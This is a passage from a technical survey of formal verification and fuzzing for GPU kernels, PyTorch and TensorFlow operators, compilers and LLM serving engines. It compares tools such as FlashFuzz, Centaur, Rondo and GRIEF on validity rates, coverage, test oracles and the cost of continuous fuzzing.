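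LARK's proofs don't establish memory safety, the property that matters most when outsiders supply the input. LARK's model of the GPU has unlimited memory, so a kernel that computes the right matrix but also writes past the end of its output buffer can still pass.

The other gap is rounding, since LARK treats all numbers as exact. In exact arithmetic, exp(x)/(1 + exp(x)) equals 1/(1 + exp(−x)). With 32-bit numbers and x = 100, exp(x) is too large to store and becomes infinity. The first formula divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number", while the second returns 1. A proof in exact arithmetic would allow a kernel to use either formula.

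*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) addresses both gaps for simpler kernels. An agent writes a CUDA kernel for a PyTorch operation, and a fixed, non-AI program translates the kernel into Lean. An SMT solver or a second agent then proves that the kernel matches PyTorch in 32-bit arithmetic. A separate tool checks for races and invalid memory accesses, under conditions that the first agent writes down. The method treats functions such as exp as unknowns and assumes that PyTorch and the kernel use the same version of them. This assumption can fail if one runs on a CPU and the other on a GPU.

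Browne and colleagues tried the method on 30 standard problems, which they chose partly because their translator could handle them. First attempts often failed, and the runs took 102 rounds with Claude Opus 5 and 131 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The kernels were new and not optimized for speed, so production kernels may be harder to translate and prove.

LARK's nine proofs are strong evidence that some useful parts of an inference engine can be verified. They apply to the kernels as they stood when Zhang and colleagues sampled them. After an edit, LARK can produce a new proof from the same definitions, so nobody has to patch the old one. People would still have to supply and review a reference for each new operation, so their work would grow with the number of new kernels, not the number of edits. That suits a project that often rewrites the same kernels better than one that supports several new models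 a week.

None of these studies follows a proof through the daily changes to a framework or an engine, and the studies of GPU kernels leave out the surrounding C++ code, such as PyTorch's dispatcher. A direct test would replay a month of commits to one directory of kernels, in order, and measure how often an agent finishes a new proof before the next commit.

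## Building fuzzing harnesses for tensor operations

Unlike a proof, a fuzzer doesn't need a formal semantics, so it can also test the C++ code around the GPU kernels. But it needs a harness for each operation, and most inputs from a careless harness never get past the operation's first few lines.

### Why random bytes fail

An operator checks the types, number of dimensions and shapes of its arguments before it does any arithmetic. *ACETest* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains that the arithmetic is different for each kind of chip, so developers put the checks first so that all the versions can share them. Most operator bugs are in the code after the checks, and an input that fails a check never reaches that code.

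Adding two tensors shows how hard it is to pass the checks by luck. PyTorch's `torch.add` follows a rule called broadcasting, which compares the two shapes from the last dimension backwards. At each position, the sizes must be equal, one of them must be 1, or one tensor must have no dimension there. The shapes [5, 3, 4, 1] and [3, 1, 1] pass, while [3, 4] and [2, 4] cause an error.

Suppose a harness gives both tensors four dimensions and picks each size at random from 1 to 16. Of the 256 possible pairs of sizes at one position, 46 (18%) are allowed. All four positions must pass, so only about one call in 1,000 reaches the addition. Coverage guidance helps only partly, because the fuzzer keeps an input that passes the check, but most later mutations of either shape make the two incompatible again.

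Naziri, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning*, measured how often random inputs were valid for PyTorch and TensorFlow functions, and found an average of 13.9%. The rate was 66% for `nn.ReLU`, which replaces negative numbers with zero and accepts almost any tensor, and zero for `torch.narrow`, which cuts a slice out of a tensor.

The documentation doesn't always explain the rules for an operation's inputs. The page for `torch.add` mentions broadcasting but defines it elsewhere. PyTorch's transposed convolution requires the output padding argument to be smaller than the stride argument, but Naziri's team found no mention of this in the documentation.

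Researchers have tried several ways around the problem. *Free Lunch for Testing* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2022) introduced FreeFuzz, which runs example code from the documentation, the developers' own tests and 202 public models, records the arguments each function receives, and mutates them. It collected arguments for 1,158 of 2,530 functions and led to 49 bug reports, 38 of which developers confirmed as new bugs. ACETest finds the calls in the code that report errors, works backwards to the conditions that lead to them, and uses an SMT solver to find inputs that avoid those conditions. It found 108 new bugs, 87 of which developers confirmed. TitanFuzz (2023) uses a language model to write and alter short Python programs, so generating new inputs is slow and takes a lot of compute. PathFinder (2025) runs some inputs, records which branches each one takes, and infers approximate conditions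 for reaching each path.

### Decoding one input

Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, took another route. They used libFuzzer, an established coverage-guided fuzzer, and built a system called FlashFuzz in which a language model writes the harnesses. One of their examples is `torch.fmod`, which computes the remainder of a division for each element, so that fmod(7, 3) is 1. The harness turns a string of bytes into a tensor like this:

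| Bytes | Content | Calculation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 in hexadecimal, or 19 | 19 mod 12 = 7 | data type number 7, 32-bit floating point |
| 2 | 0A in hexadecimal, or 10 | 10 mod 4 = 2 | two dimensions |
| 3 to 6 | one integer | mod 16 gives 3 | first size is 3 |
| 7 to 10 | one integer | mod 16 gives 4 | second size is 4 |
| 11 to 58 | 48 bytes | 4 bytes per number | the 12 elements |

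The result is a 3 × 4 tensor of 32-bit numbers. The remainder always falls within the allowed range, so every byte produces a valid data type.

Mutating a single byte can change the tensor's data type or shape. If the first byte goes from 13 to 14, the remainder becomes 8, which stands for 8-bit integers, and the 12 elements take up 12 bytes instead of 48. If the second byte goes from 0A to 0B, the tensor gets a third dimension. The harness then reads the third size from the four bytes that used to hold the first element, so the shape in the paper's example becomes [3, 4, 2].

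These choices also limit what the fuzzer can find. FlashFuzz's inputs are 128 bytes long, and the harness fills any missing elements with 1. The type and shape of a two-dimensional tensor take up ten bytes, which leaves room for 29 elements of 32 bits each. In a 10 × 10 tensor, the fuzzer would choose those 29 elements and the other 71 would be 1. By default, tensors have at most three dimensions, each smaller than 16, so they can't exceed 3,375 elements. vLLM recently fixed 32-bit integer overflows in kernels for long inputs, and a harness with these limits would probably never trigger such a fault.

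*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes a fuzzer that picks each size from a list of values such as 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025, which deliberately includes awkward ones. In a companion experiment, the fuzzer caught none of the bugs that depend on shape once the boundary values were removed from the lists. The description of a matrix multiplication gives one input the shape [M, K] and the other [K, N], and the fuzzer chooses K only once so that the shapes match.

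For `fmod`, Qin's team lists the constraints that a second tensor must have the same shape as the first and that a scalar divisor must not be zero. PyTorch also accepts tensors of different shapes if they can be broadcast together, so a harness that enforced the first constraint would leave the broadcasting code untested. The fuzzer still found that a certain large negative divisor to `fmod` crashed the whole process, a bug which PyTorch's developers confirmed.

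### Six constraints on a convolution

A convolution slides a small filter across an image. At each position it multiplies the overlapping numbers and adds up the products. TensorFlow's `Conv2D` takes a batch of images with the shape [images, height, width, channels]; a colour photograph, for example, has three channels. The filter has the shape [height, width, input channels, output channels]. A third argument, the strides, sets how far the filter moves along each dimension of the input at every step.

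| Constraint | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| The input has four dimensions | always builds four |
| The data type is one of six | divides a byte by six and uses the remainder |
| The filter has four dimensions | always builds four |
| The filter's third size equals the input's fourth | copies the size from the input |
| The strides consist of four numbers | always builds four |
| The first and last strides are 1 | writes 1 in both places |

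The language model combined three techniques: mapping any value into the allowed range, filling in fixed values, and copying a value from another argument. Suppose the bytes produce an input of shape [2, 5, 5, 3]. The harness copies the 3 into the filter's shape, which might be [2, 2, 3, 8]. With every stride set to 1 and no padding, the filter fits in four positions along each side of the image, so the output has shape [2, 4, 4, 8].

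Many of TensorFlow's memory errors came from kernels that didn't check their arguments. A harness that generates only valid arguments, such as a filter that always matches its input, would never expose these missing checks. A harness should therefore occasionally break each rule for valid arguments, even though this lowers its validity rate.

### What the generated harnesses achieved

To produce a harness, FlashFuzz gives Claude Sonnet 4.0 the function's documentation, a C++ template and helper functions that turn bytes into a data type, a shape or a tensor. It then compiles the result and checks that the harness calls the right function. If either step fails, FlashFuzz prompts the model again with a description of the problem, up to a limit.

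| Outcome | PyTorch functions | TensorFlow functions |
|---|---|---|
| The harness runs | 1,151 (73%) | 662 (46%) |
| It fails to compile or link | 340 | 741 |
| It doesn't call the requested function | 72 | 43 |
| It fails when it runs | 13 | 6 |
| Total | 1,576 | 1,452 |

Qin and colleagues looked at ten randomly chosen harnesses that failed to build or run. Six had syntax errors or used the library incorrectly, and the other four failed because the function didn't exist in the C++ part of the library. In ten more cases, where the harness didn't call the requested function, the model called a similar one instead each time. These small samples suggest that a better model could fix many of the failures, but not all.

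Claude Sonnet 4.0 dates from 2025, and agents have since done more of this work on their own. In *FuzzAgent* (2026), Lyu, Chen and colleagues had agents fuzz 20 software libraries, starting from only the source code. The agents completed the whole process for every library without human help, for $3.17 per library, and found 102 new bugs. They also examined the program's state at each crash to work out whether the bug was in the library or the harness. FlashFuzz has no working harness for 1,215 functions. Even if each function cost as much as a whole library, the total would be less than $4,000.

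The next table compares FlashFuzz with three other tools. Each row compares it with one of them, using only the functions both support and ten minutes of fuzzing per function. Each cell gives FlashFuzz's result first.

| Rival | Validity rate, PyTorch | Validity rate, TensorFlow | Crashes, PyTorch | Crashes, TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACETest | 66% / 53% | 95% / 39% | 5 / 0 | 21 / 3 |
| PathFinder | 63% / 62% | 95% / 18% | 5 / 0 | 16 / 5 |
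| TitanFuzz | 66% / 61% | 92% / 54% | 17 / 1 | 25 / 13 |

On PyTorch, FlashFuzz's main advantage is speed, because its validity rate is hardly better than PathFinder's. It ran 270 million inputs while PathFinder ran 58 million. In its comparison with TitanFuzz, it ran 244 million while TitanFuzz ran about 207,000.

FlashFuzz's very high validity rates on TensorFlow are probably inflated, because TensorFlow does some of its input checking in Python and FlashFuzz calls the C++ code directly. An input that Python would have rejected can therefore count as valid, and ordinary users may not be able to trigger a crash that it causes.

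FlashFuzz found more crashes than TitanFuzz on TensorFlow, but it missed 12 that TitanFuzz found, and only one crash was common to both. FlashFuzz's lead in branch coverage on TensorFlow was also marginal in two of the three comparisons, against TitanFuzz throughout and against ACETest after the first three minutes. Qin's team concludes that coverage-guided fuzzing works on these libraries and recommends it as a baseline for future research. The results support this for the 60% of functions that have a harness, but they don't support dropping the other methods, at least for TensorFlow.

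### Valid inputs are not enough

To find out which parts of the prompt matter, Qin's team removed the documentation, the helper functions or both, and tested 100 functions from each library.

| Prompt | Validity rate | Branches reached | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, full prompt | 65% | 2,501 | 2 |
| PyTorch, no documentation | 34% | 1,985 | 2 |
| PyTorch, no helper functions | 77% | 1,140 | 0 |
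| PyTorch, neither | 24% | 420 | 0 |
| TensorFlow, full prompt | 93% | 1,336 | 9 |
| TensorFlow, no documentation | 61% | 593 | 9 |
| TensorFlow, no helper functions | 76% | 581 | 0 |
| TensorFlow, neither | 54% | 356 | 1 |

The crash counts are biased toward the full prompt because the team deliberately included functions in which the full version had already found crashes. The other two columns are more informative. On PyTorch, removing the helper functions raised the validity rate to 77% but cut the number of branches by more than half, probably because the model wrote simpler code to build tensors, with less variety in types and shapes. A harness that always passed the same 2 × 2 matrix would have a validity rate of 100% but find almost no bugs.

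Centaur, a tool by Naziri and colleagues, uses a language model to propose formal rules for a function's arguments, such as the broadcasting rule. It discards the rules that known valid inputs break, then uses an SMT solver to generate inputs that satisfy the rest. About 98% of its inputs were valid for PyTorch and 99% for TensorFlow, far higher rates than those of the tools it was compared with. But it covered only slightly more branches than ACETest and TitanFuzz, and the difference was not statistically significant.

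### From a crash to a bug report

For its main search, Qin's team fuzzed each function for eight hours on the then-latest versions of both libraries. It reported 47 bugs to the developers, who confirmed 41, rejected four, marked one as a duplicate and had yet to answer one. The team counts the confirmed and unanswered reports as 42 new bugs. By the time of the paper, developers had fixed seven in PyTorch and one in TensorFlow.

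One of the bugs is in `torch.combinations`, which lists every way of choosing r elements from a list of n. The failing call was meant to list selections of 10 from 11 numbers, with repeats allowed. There are 184,756 of these, which is manageable, but the C++ code first builds all 11¹⁰ (about 26 billion) ordered sequences and then discards most of them. The call used up memory and hung. Checking the arguments would not have prevented this, because they were valid.

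Sorting real bugs from false alarms took people 10 to 30 minutes per suspected bug. They had to reproduce the crash, check that it was new, and translate the bytes into a Python call that failed in the same way. The team reported only failures it could reproduce from Python. A language model helped with the translation, but people still had to shrink large tensors by hand and fix errors in the model's Python code.

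### Deciding that a result is wrong

Besides reporting crashes, FlashFuzz runs each call on a CPU and a GPU and reports a possible bug if only one of them raises an error or if their outputs differ too much. This comparison found 14 of the 42 bugs. In one, TensorFlow added a row of numbers to a 2 × 6 table without an error on the CPU but aborted the process on the GPU.

FlashFuzz allows a relative difference of 0.01 and an absolute difference of 0.001. Combined as in the comparison of five platforms by Wen and colleagues, these limits accept outputs a and b if

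|a − b| ≤ 0.001 + 0.01 × |b|.

Some serious errors would pass this test. If the correct values are all around 0.0005, as gradients often are, a GPU kernel that returns only zeros would pass. So would a kernel that makes every output 1% too large. In a network that uses this kernel 100 times in a row without rescaling in between, the final result could be about 2.7 times (1.01¹⁰⁰) the correct value.

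A stricter tolerance would cause false alarms for less precise data types. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, neighbouring numbers can be almost 0.8% apart. In the 32-bit format, the gap is 65,536 times smaller, so a 1% tolerance that suits bfloat16 is extremely loose. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* sets a separate tolerance for each combination of operation and data type. It compares the kernel's output with a 64-bit calculation instead of with another device's output.

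Comparing CPU and GPU results can't reveal a mistake that both make, whatever the tolerance. Duan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing*, compared functions that do the same job in up to seven libraries. They found 72 discrepancies, and developers have confirmed 25 of them as bugs so far. In one, TensorFlow's inverse error function, which is used in statistics, returned infinity instead of about 3.83 for the largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1. TensorFlow's developers have fixed the function.

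The team then ran 50 of the inputs on both a CPU and a GPU. The CPU and GPU results agreed every time, so FlashFuzz's oracle would not have reported any of these cases. The 50 inputs came from comparing libraries on CPUs, so the test doesn't show how many bugs comparing devices would miss overall.

With a tolerance of 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the oracle still caught all 68 discrepancies that were not crashes, but with 0.01 it missed eight. Comparing libraries works only for operations that at least two of them offer, and it doesn't show which library is wrong.

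Some wrong results need an oracle made for the occasion. TransFuzz, a tool by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, takes its oracles from old bug reports:

1. A language model reads a PyTorch bug report and its fix. It notes which function was faulty, what triggered the fault and how a test could recognise it. In one report, a function that checks whether a GPU supports bfloat16 raised an error on a machine without a GPU, where it should have returned "False".
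2. The tool looks for functions with a similar purpose, such as the equivalent check for Intel GPUs.
3. A language model adapts the trigger and the test to the new function, and the tool runs the result.
4. Another series of prompts examines each failure and discards those that look like false alarms.

TransFuzz found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, which don't produce a crash or an error message. Comparing CPU and GPU results could not have revealed 30 of them. More than half involved several functions working together, so a harness that calls a single function would miss those.

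Around two in seven of the silent bugs TransFuzz reported were false alarms, even after its last step. Its transfers from old bugs can go wrong in simple ways. One old bug made the result of a multiplication depend on the order of its arguments, so the language model wrote a test requiring `fmod` to give the same result in either order. But the order should matter for `fmod`, since fmod(7, 3) is 1 and fmod(3, 7) is 3. TransFuzz itself discarded this test.

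Memory errors on GPUs can also escape these oracles. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) lists a confirmed bug in which TensorFlow's convolution kernel silently reads outside its memory. The process may crash only later, somewhere else.

### Why developers reject reports

Developers rejected four of FlashFuzz's PyTorch reports, either because the behaviour matched the documentation or because they considered the difference between CPU and GPU results acceptable. Centaur's team reported a case in which the CPU and GPU outputs differed by more than a billion. PyTorch's developers replied that the linear algebra libraries on the two devices round differently.

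This is less absurd than it sounds. Consider two equations:

x + y = 2
x + (1 + d)y = 3

Subtracting the first from the second gives dy = 1, so y = 1/d. If d is the smallest step above 1 that a 32-bit number can represent, about 0.00000012, then y is about 8.4 million. If one library rounds 1 + d up by a single step, d doubles and y becomes about 4.2 million. The two answers exactly solve almost identical equations, yet they are 4.2 million apart. Some operations therefore can't be judged by the distance between two outputs. A better oracle for this one would put the solution back into the equations and check whether the remaining error is small compared with the numbers involved.

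For other operations, even the developers need time to decide whether a result is a bug. TransFuzz found that PyTorch's compiler produced different gradients from the ordinary mode for an attention function. The developers first marked the report as high priority, but after several rounds of discussion they concluded that the compiler's optimisations had caused an acceptable rounding difference.

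## Reading coverage figures and keeping a fuzzing campaign current

People who say a codebase is well fuzzed usually quote a coverage figure. These figures depend heavily on which code the testers counted, and they are weak evidence of whether the tests would detect a wrong result.

### What the figure counts

The two usual coverage measures, line coverage and branch coverage, can differ for the same test. For example, the C function `abs_all` stores n absolute values in a block with room for m, or returns −1 if they don't fit. It has four branches, because the size check can succeed or fail and the loop can continue or stop. A test with n = 3 and m = 5 executes every line, since `return -1` is on the same line as the size check, so line coverage is 100%. But the test takes only three of the four branches, so branch coverage is 75%. A second test with n = 4 and m = 3 takes the fourth branch,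 where the function returns −1.

Suppose the programmer had written `i <= n` in the loop instead of `i < n`. The same two tests would still reach 100% on both measures. The first test would read one number past the end of the input and write one extra result, but the output block has room for it, so the program would probably not crash.

The branch coverage figures for FlashFuzz cover only two directories of C++ code, one with PyTorch's built-in kernels and one with TensorFlow's. Qin and colleagues left out everything else so that large amounts of irrelevant code wouldn't distort the comparison between tools. That is a sensible way to rank fuzzers, but it excludes PyTorch's dispatcher, gradient recording and compiler. The team also measured coverage on machines without GPUs, so the figures don't cover CUDA kernels.

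Counting different code gives very different numbers. Naziri and colleagues measured Centaur's coverage with the same PyTorch version (2.2.0) and measuring tool that Qin's team used to compare coverage. Centaur reached an average of almost 10,000 branches per PyTorch function, while FlashFuzz's harnesses for 100 functions together reached 2,501. The most likely explanation is that Centaur's figure includes code that almost every call runs. When Naziri's team removed the documentation, feedback and example rules that help Centaur's language model, separately and then all together, the PyTorch average stayed between 9,948 and 9,984.

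Papers often report only the gain over rival tools. On average, Centaur covered 203 more branches per function than TitanFuzz, 150 more than ACETest and 9,608 more than PathFinder. On a base of roughly 10,000 branches, the gains over TitanFuzz and ACETest are about 2% or less. The gain over PathFinder is much larger, mainly because PathFinder concentrates on a limited part of the C++ code. Readers can't tell from these numbers how much of PyTorch remains untested.

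### Percentages and their denominators

A few recent papers give enough information to compare the code covered with the total. Duan and colleagues published line coverage percentages for XAMT, a tool that compares equivalent functions in different libraries. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of Python lines covered by its tool, FUEL, and several rivals, along with the size of each library. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (Ge, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage of only the Python code in PyTorch's compiler, using a tool called Rondo.

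| Tool | What the percentage counts | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| XAMT | lines of the library, after 12 hours | 25.2% | 26.7% |
| FUEL | lines of Python, after 24 hours | 30.1% | 33.0% |
| TitanFuzz | lines of Python, after 24 hours | 30.5% | 35.0% |
| NeuRI | lines of Python, after 24 hours | 28.6% | 26.8% |
| Rondo | lines of Python in three compiler packages, after 600 tests | 14.9% | not measured |

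The percentages for FUEL, TitanFuzz and NeuRI are the number of covered lines divided by the library's line count. They are too low if that count includes lines that can't run, such as comments.

Coverage figures also make tests look more thorough than they are. Importing a Python file runs its top-level lines, including the first line of every function definition, so a program that only imports PyTorch already covers part of it. NeuRI, which builds random networks from operators, ran 632,310 tests on PyTorch in 24 hours, while FUEL ran 3,587. Their coverage differs by less than two percentage points, which suggests that almost any test would reach most of the covered lines.

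All of these campaigns lasted a day or less, so a longer one could probably reach higher coverage. Testing more functions may help more than testing the same ones for longer. Duan and colleagues increased the number of functions tested from 839 to 2,563 and the number of libraries from five to seven, while keeping the total time at 12 hours. Coverage of PyTorch rose from 20.0% to 25.2%, although part of the increase may come from newer library versions and a wider range of inputs.

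### More coverage does not mean more bugs

FUEL tests small neural networks instead of single functions. One language model writes a network, and FUEL runs it with and without the framework's compiler. It reports a possible bug if the outputs differ or only one run fails. A second language model reads the outcome (a list of newly covered code, a bug report or an error message) and uses it to give advice on writing the next network. A search procedure also suggests operators, favouring ones FUEL has rarely used, because language models tend to choose common ones.

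Yang and colleagues gave FUEL and four other fuzzers 24 hours each on PyTorch, with the same oracle:

| Tool | Tests | Valid tests | Lines covered | Bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUEL | 3,587 | 78% | 97,195 | 8 |
| TitanFuzz | 40,721 | 90% | 98,487 | 0 |
| WhiteFox | 7,651 | 52% | 88,390 | 1 |
| NNSmith | 103,248 | 100% | 87,922 | 1 |
| NeuRI | 632,310 | 93% | 92,274 | 2 |

TitanFuzz covered the most lines but found no bugs. This is partly because it dates from 2023, so developers have had time to fix the bugs it can find. It also tests operators one at a time, while many compiler bugs appear only when the compiler merges several operators into one kernel.

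FUEL found a bug of this kind in PyTorch's compiler. The network padded a block of numbers, flattened it, cut it in half and subtracted one half from the other. The compiler merged these steps and wrongly assumed that a value was always positive, when it could also be zero. One of the outputs was −2.3608 with the compiler and −1.7754 without it. PyTorch's developers gave the bug their highest priority and fixed it. Yang's team reported 104 bugs, 98 of them in PyTorch, and developers confirmed 93.

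The team also ran FUEL with parts switched off, in shorter runs of 1,000 rounds. The full version found six bugs. Without coverage information, it covered 6% fewer lines and found five bugs. Without the bug reports, its coverage fell by only 1%, but it found two bugs. These counts are too small to be conclusive, but they fit the table above, where coverage is a poor guide to the number of bugs found.

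Duan's team has better evidence on wrong results. XAMT feeds functions a mixture of ordinary numbers and extreme ones, such as infinity, negative zero and values at the edge of what a data type can store. Removing the extreme values lowered average coverage only from 26.3% to 25.6%, but the tool then reproduced 50 of its 72 known discrepancies. The full version necessarily found all 72, because the list came from its own campaign. Still, about 30% of the discrepancies depended on inputs that added less than one percentage point of coverage.

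Older tools missed most of the bugs XAMT found, even in functions they tested. FreeFuzz, which mutates arguments from example code, found 2 of the 15 bugs in functions it tested. DeepREL, which compares similar functions within one library, found 1 of 11.

Centaur's results show that a high rate of valid inputs does not guarantee high coverage. It supports 512 PyTorch functions and 522 TensorFlow functions, and led to 26 bug reports, of which developers confirmed 18. In one, a call to shuffle an image's two channels in three groups crashed the whole PyTorch process. But after ten minutes per function on TensorFlow, TitanFuzz had covered more branches than Centaur. Some of TensorFlow's fastest kernels run only on particular memory layouts, so a valid input may never reach them. For 8-bit integers, for example, oneDNN expects the channel dimension to line up with blocks of 16 bytes. TitanFuzz's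 language model had apparently learned such rules, while Centaur's rules describe only which inputs are valid.

### Sequences of calls

PyTorch's compiler reuses compiled code for later calls. Before reusing code, it checks conditions called guards, for example that the input still has the same shape. If a guard is missing, a call can run code compiled for an earlier call that doesn't suit the new input, and return the wrong answer.

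Ge's team describes two Python functions whose code has the same structure, but one adds its inputs and the other multiplies them. A program calls the adding function on 6 and 3 and correctly gets 9. It then calls the multiplying function on the same inputs and gets 9 instead of 18, because PyTorch reuses the code for addition. A harness that tested each function in a fresh process would miss the bug.

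Other cases affect training. In one, a program ran a model without asking for gradients, then ran it again with gradients switched on. The compiler reused the code from the first run, so the output was correct but no gradients were produced, and the weights would never have been updated. An oracle that checked only outputs would have missed this bug. Of the 26 public bug reports that Ge and colleagues studied, 17 involved compiled code that the compiler should no longer have used. In the other nine, the code was still usable but worked with outdated values.

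Rondo searches for such bugs by changing sequences of calls. It can repeat an earlier call, change a weight between two calls, switch gradients on or off, or alter an input's shape or data type. It then runs the sequence in three ways:

1. without the compiler;
2. with the compiler, clearing its stored code before every call;
3. with the compiler, keeping its stored code throughout.

If a call goes wrong, Rondo repeats it with the same inputs and weights, once with the stored code and once without. In the addition example, clearing the stored code gives the correct 18, which shows that the earlier call caused the error. Rondo then tries to remove calls that aren't needed to reproduce the bug, so that developers get a shorter example.

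It found 117 bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and MindSpore. In 35 of them, including 22 of the 30 in PyTorch, the error depended on earlier calls. The team reported 39 bugs, and developers confirmed 35 of those.

Line coverage barely changes when a fuzzer tests sequences of calls instead of single calls. Rondo reached 14.9% of the compiler's Python lines, and random sequences of calls reached 14.2%. NNSmith and OATest, which test one call at a time, reached 14.1%. Ge's team therefore also measured how many different transitions between calls each method produced, such as a change of weights followed by reuse of old code. On a scale from 0 to 1, Rondo scored 0.24, random sequences 0.12, and the two single-call tools 0. The team designed this measure, so it suits Rondo, but tools that test one call at a time would probably score 0 on any measure of sequences.

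Call sequences have no natural total from which to calculate a coverage percentage. With ten possible calls at each step, there are 10,000 sequences of four calls and 100 million of eight. A tester can count the transitions reached, as Ge's team does, but the coverage percentage depends on which transitions someone listed.

### Requests that interfere with one another

An inference engine has the same problem when it serves many users at once, because their requests share batches and stored results. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026), by Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, presents GRIEF, a fuzzer for vLLM and a similar engine, SGLang. Its input is a timed list of events, such as "send request 1 at 0 milliseconds, send request 2 at 40, cancel request 1 at 55". GRIEF shifts the times, adds or removes events, and joins pieces of different lists. It guides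 its search with response times, memory use and events in the engine's cache instead of code coverage.

Rounding alone can change a language model's text, so GRIEF checks a suspicious answer before reporting a bug. It replays the request under controlled conditions and finds the first token that differs. Suppose the engine answered "12" under load and "15" in the replay. GRIEF dismisses the case if the replay gave "15" a probability of 49% and "12" a probability of 48%, because a tiny rounding difference could explain the switch. It reports a bug if the replay gave "12" a probability of one in a million, which rounding can't plausibly explain.

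Eight hours on each engine, with a small model, led to 15 suspected vulnerabilities. Developers have confirmed ten, and two have CVE numbers. Zhao and colleagues break 13 of them down by type:

| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request corrupts the stored results of another | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| One request slows down others | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The engine crashes or hangs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

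All of these failures came from requests that followed the engines' documented rules. In one case, a user's answer contained a wrong value copied from another user's request. In another, a single request with an unusual but permitted combination of settings made other users wait 1,361 times as long for their first token, and then stopped their requests completely. The server reported no error.

The SGLang crash involved adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model for one task. Requests with adapters and requests without them each worked separately, but under heavy load the engine combined the two kinds into a batch that it couldn't process. It crashed only after answering several unrelated requests, so the logs contained few clues, and a developer would need the full timed list of events to reproduce the failure.

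A harness that calls one function in one process also can't reach the code that runs when several GPUs exchange data. The NCCL overflow that vLLM fixed was in such code. GRIEF's published design is for a single GPU, so it doesn't cover that code either.

### Machine time and human time

FlashFuzz's main search gave each function eight hours on one processor core. For the 1,151 PyTorch functions that have a harness, that is

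1,151 × 8 = 9,208 core-hours,

or 92 hours on 100 cores. PyTorch merges about 215 commits in that time, at its recent pace of 56 a day. On 400 cores the whole campaign would take less than a day. If a core costs five cents an hour, which is only an assumption, the campaign costs about $460. Adding the 662 TensorFlow functions would bring the total to 14,504 core-hours.

Most of the 215 commits leave any given kernel unchanged, so most fuzzing results would still apply when the campaign ended. Machine time therefore isn't what stops a project of PyTorch's size from fuzzing its CPU functions continuously.

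Machine time matters more for the tools that test combinations. FUEL takes about 24 seconds per round, mostly because its language model has to process a lot of text, so it ran only 3,587 tests in a day. FlashFuzz ran 270 million inputs in 88 core-hours in one of its comparisons. GRIEF needs a GPU running a model and has to wait for the model's responses.

People's time is harder to get. At 10 to 30 minutes per suspected bug, the 47 that Qin's team reported must have taken it roughly 8 to 24 hours, and false alarms took more. Developers then have to fix the bugs. They had fixed only eight of FlashFuzz's 41 confirmed bugs by the time of the paper, and one of Centaur's 18. Delay also harms the fuzzing. By default, libFuzzer stops at the first crash, so a bug near the start of a function can keep it from testing the code after that point until someone fixes the bug or changes the harness to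 avoid it.

Harnesses also go out of date, sometimes without an error. If a function gains an optional argument, the old harness still compiles and runs but always uses the default, so the new code goes untested. One defence is to record each harness's validity rate and coverage after every build. If the validity rate drops from 65% to 5% overnight, the function probably changed which inputs it accepts. If the harness reaches a smaller share of the function's branches than before, the function probably has new code.

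A fuzzer's saved inputs can also go stale. A project can replay them in minutes after each change, but their meaning depends on the harness. In FlashFuzz's harness for `torch.fmod`, a first byte of 19 selects data type number 7, because the harness divides the byte by 12 and uses the remainder. If PyTorch added a type and the harness then divided by 13, the same byte would select type number 6. Every saved input whose first byte is 12 or more could turn into a different tensor, and the collection would lose much of its value. A harness can avoid this by using a fixed table of types with spare positions for new ones.

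Language models have made it much cheaper to rewrite harnesses. Centaur's rules cost about 30 cents per PyTorch function, so regenerating them for all 512 functions would cost around $160. Someone must still check that a rewritten harness tests the same behaviour as before. For single functions on CPUs, fuzzing is therefore limited mainly by the attention needed to check harnesses, sort failures and fix bugs. Agents can do part of this work, but a developer must still decide whether a surprising result is a bug.

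### Fuzzing every change

Continuous fuzzing runs all the harnesses around the clock on recent versions of the main branch and a few of them briefly on each proposed change. Google's OSS-Fuzz does the around-the-clock fuzzing free for open-source projects that it accepts, and its companion, CIFuzz, fuzzes the proposed changes. CIFuzz builds the harnesses with the proposed change, uses earlier coverage data to choose those that reach the changed files, and fuzzes for ten minutes in total by default. It reports a crash only if the crash doesn't also occur in an older build, so that developers don't have to deal with bugs their change didn't introduce.

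Running only the harnesses relevant to each commit greatly reduces the computation needed to fuzz a project like PyTorch. Running all 1,151 for ten minutes each would take 192 core-hours per commit. At 56 commits a day, that would keep almost 450 cores continuously busy, not counting the time to build PyTorch with the fuzzer's instrumentation. If a typical change affected 12 functions, their harnesses would take two core-hours per commit, which five cores could handle. This selection doesn't work for changes to shared code, such as the broadcasting rules, because they affect hundreds of functions at once. The round-the-clock fuzzing job has to catch bugs from those changes after the merge.

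Ten minutes of fuzzing is enough to find shallow crashes. GRIEF's and Rondo's bugs took longer searches to find, and a crash-only check would miss most of them anyway. A project could instead save the sequences and request lists that once exposed a bug and replay them on every change, which takes little more time than an ordinary test.

TensorFlow and llama.cpp had both joined OSS-Fuzz by 2025. Membership changes, so anyone assessing a project should look it up. OSS-Fuzz keeps one folder per project in a public repository, and this command, run at the top of a copy, lists the relevant ones:

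```
ls projects | grep -i -E 'torch|tensorflow|llama|vllm'
```

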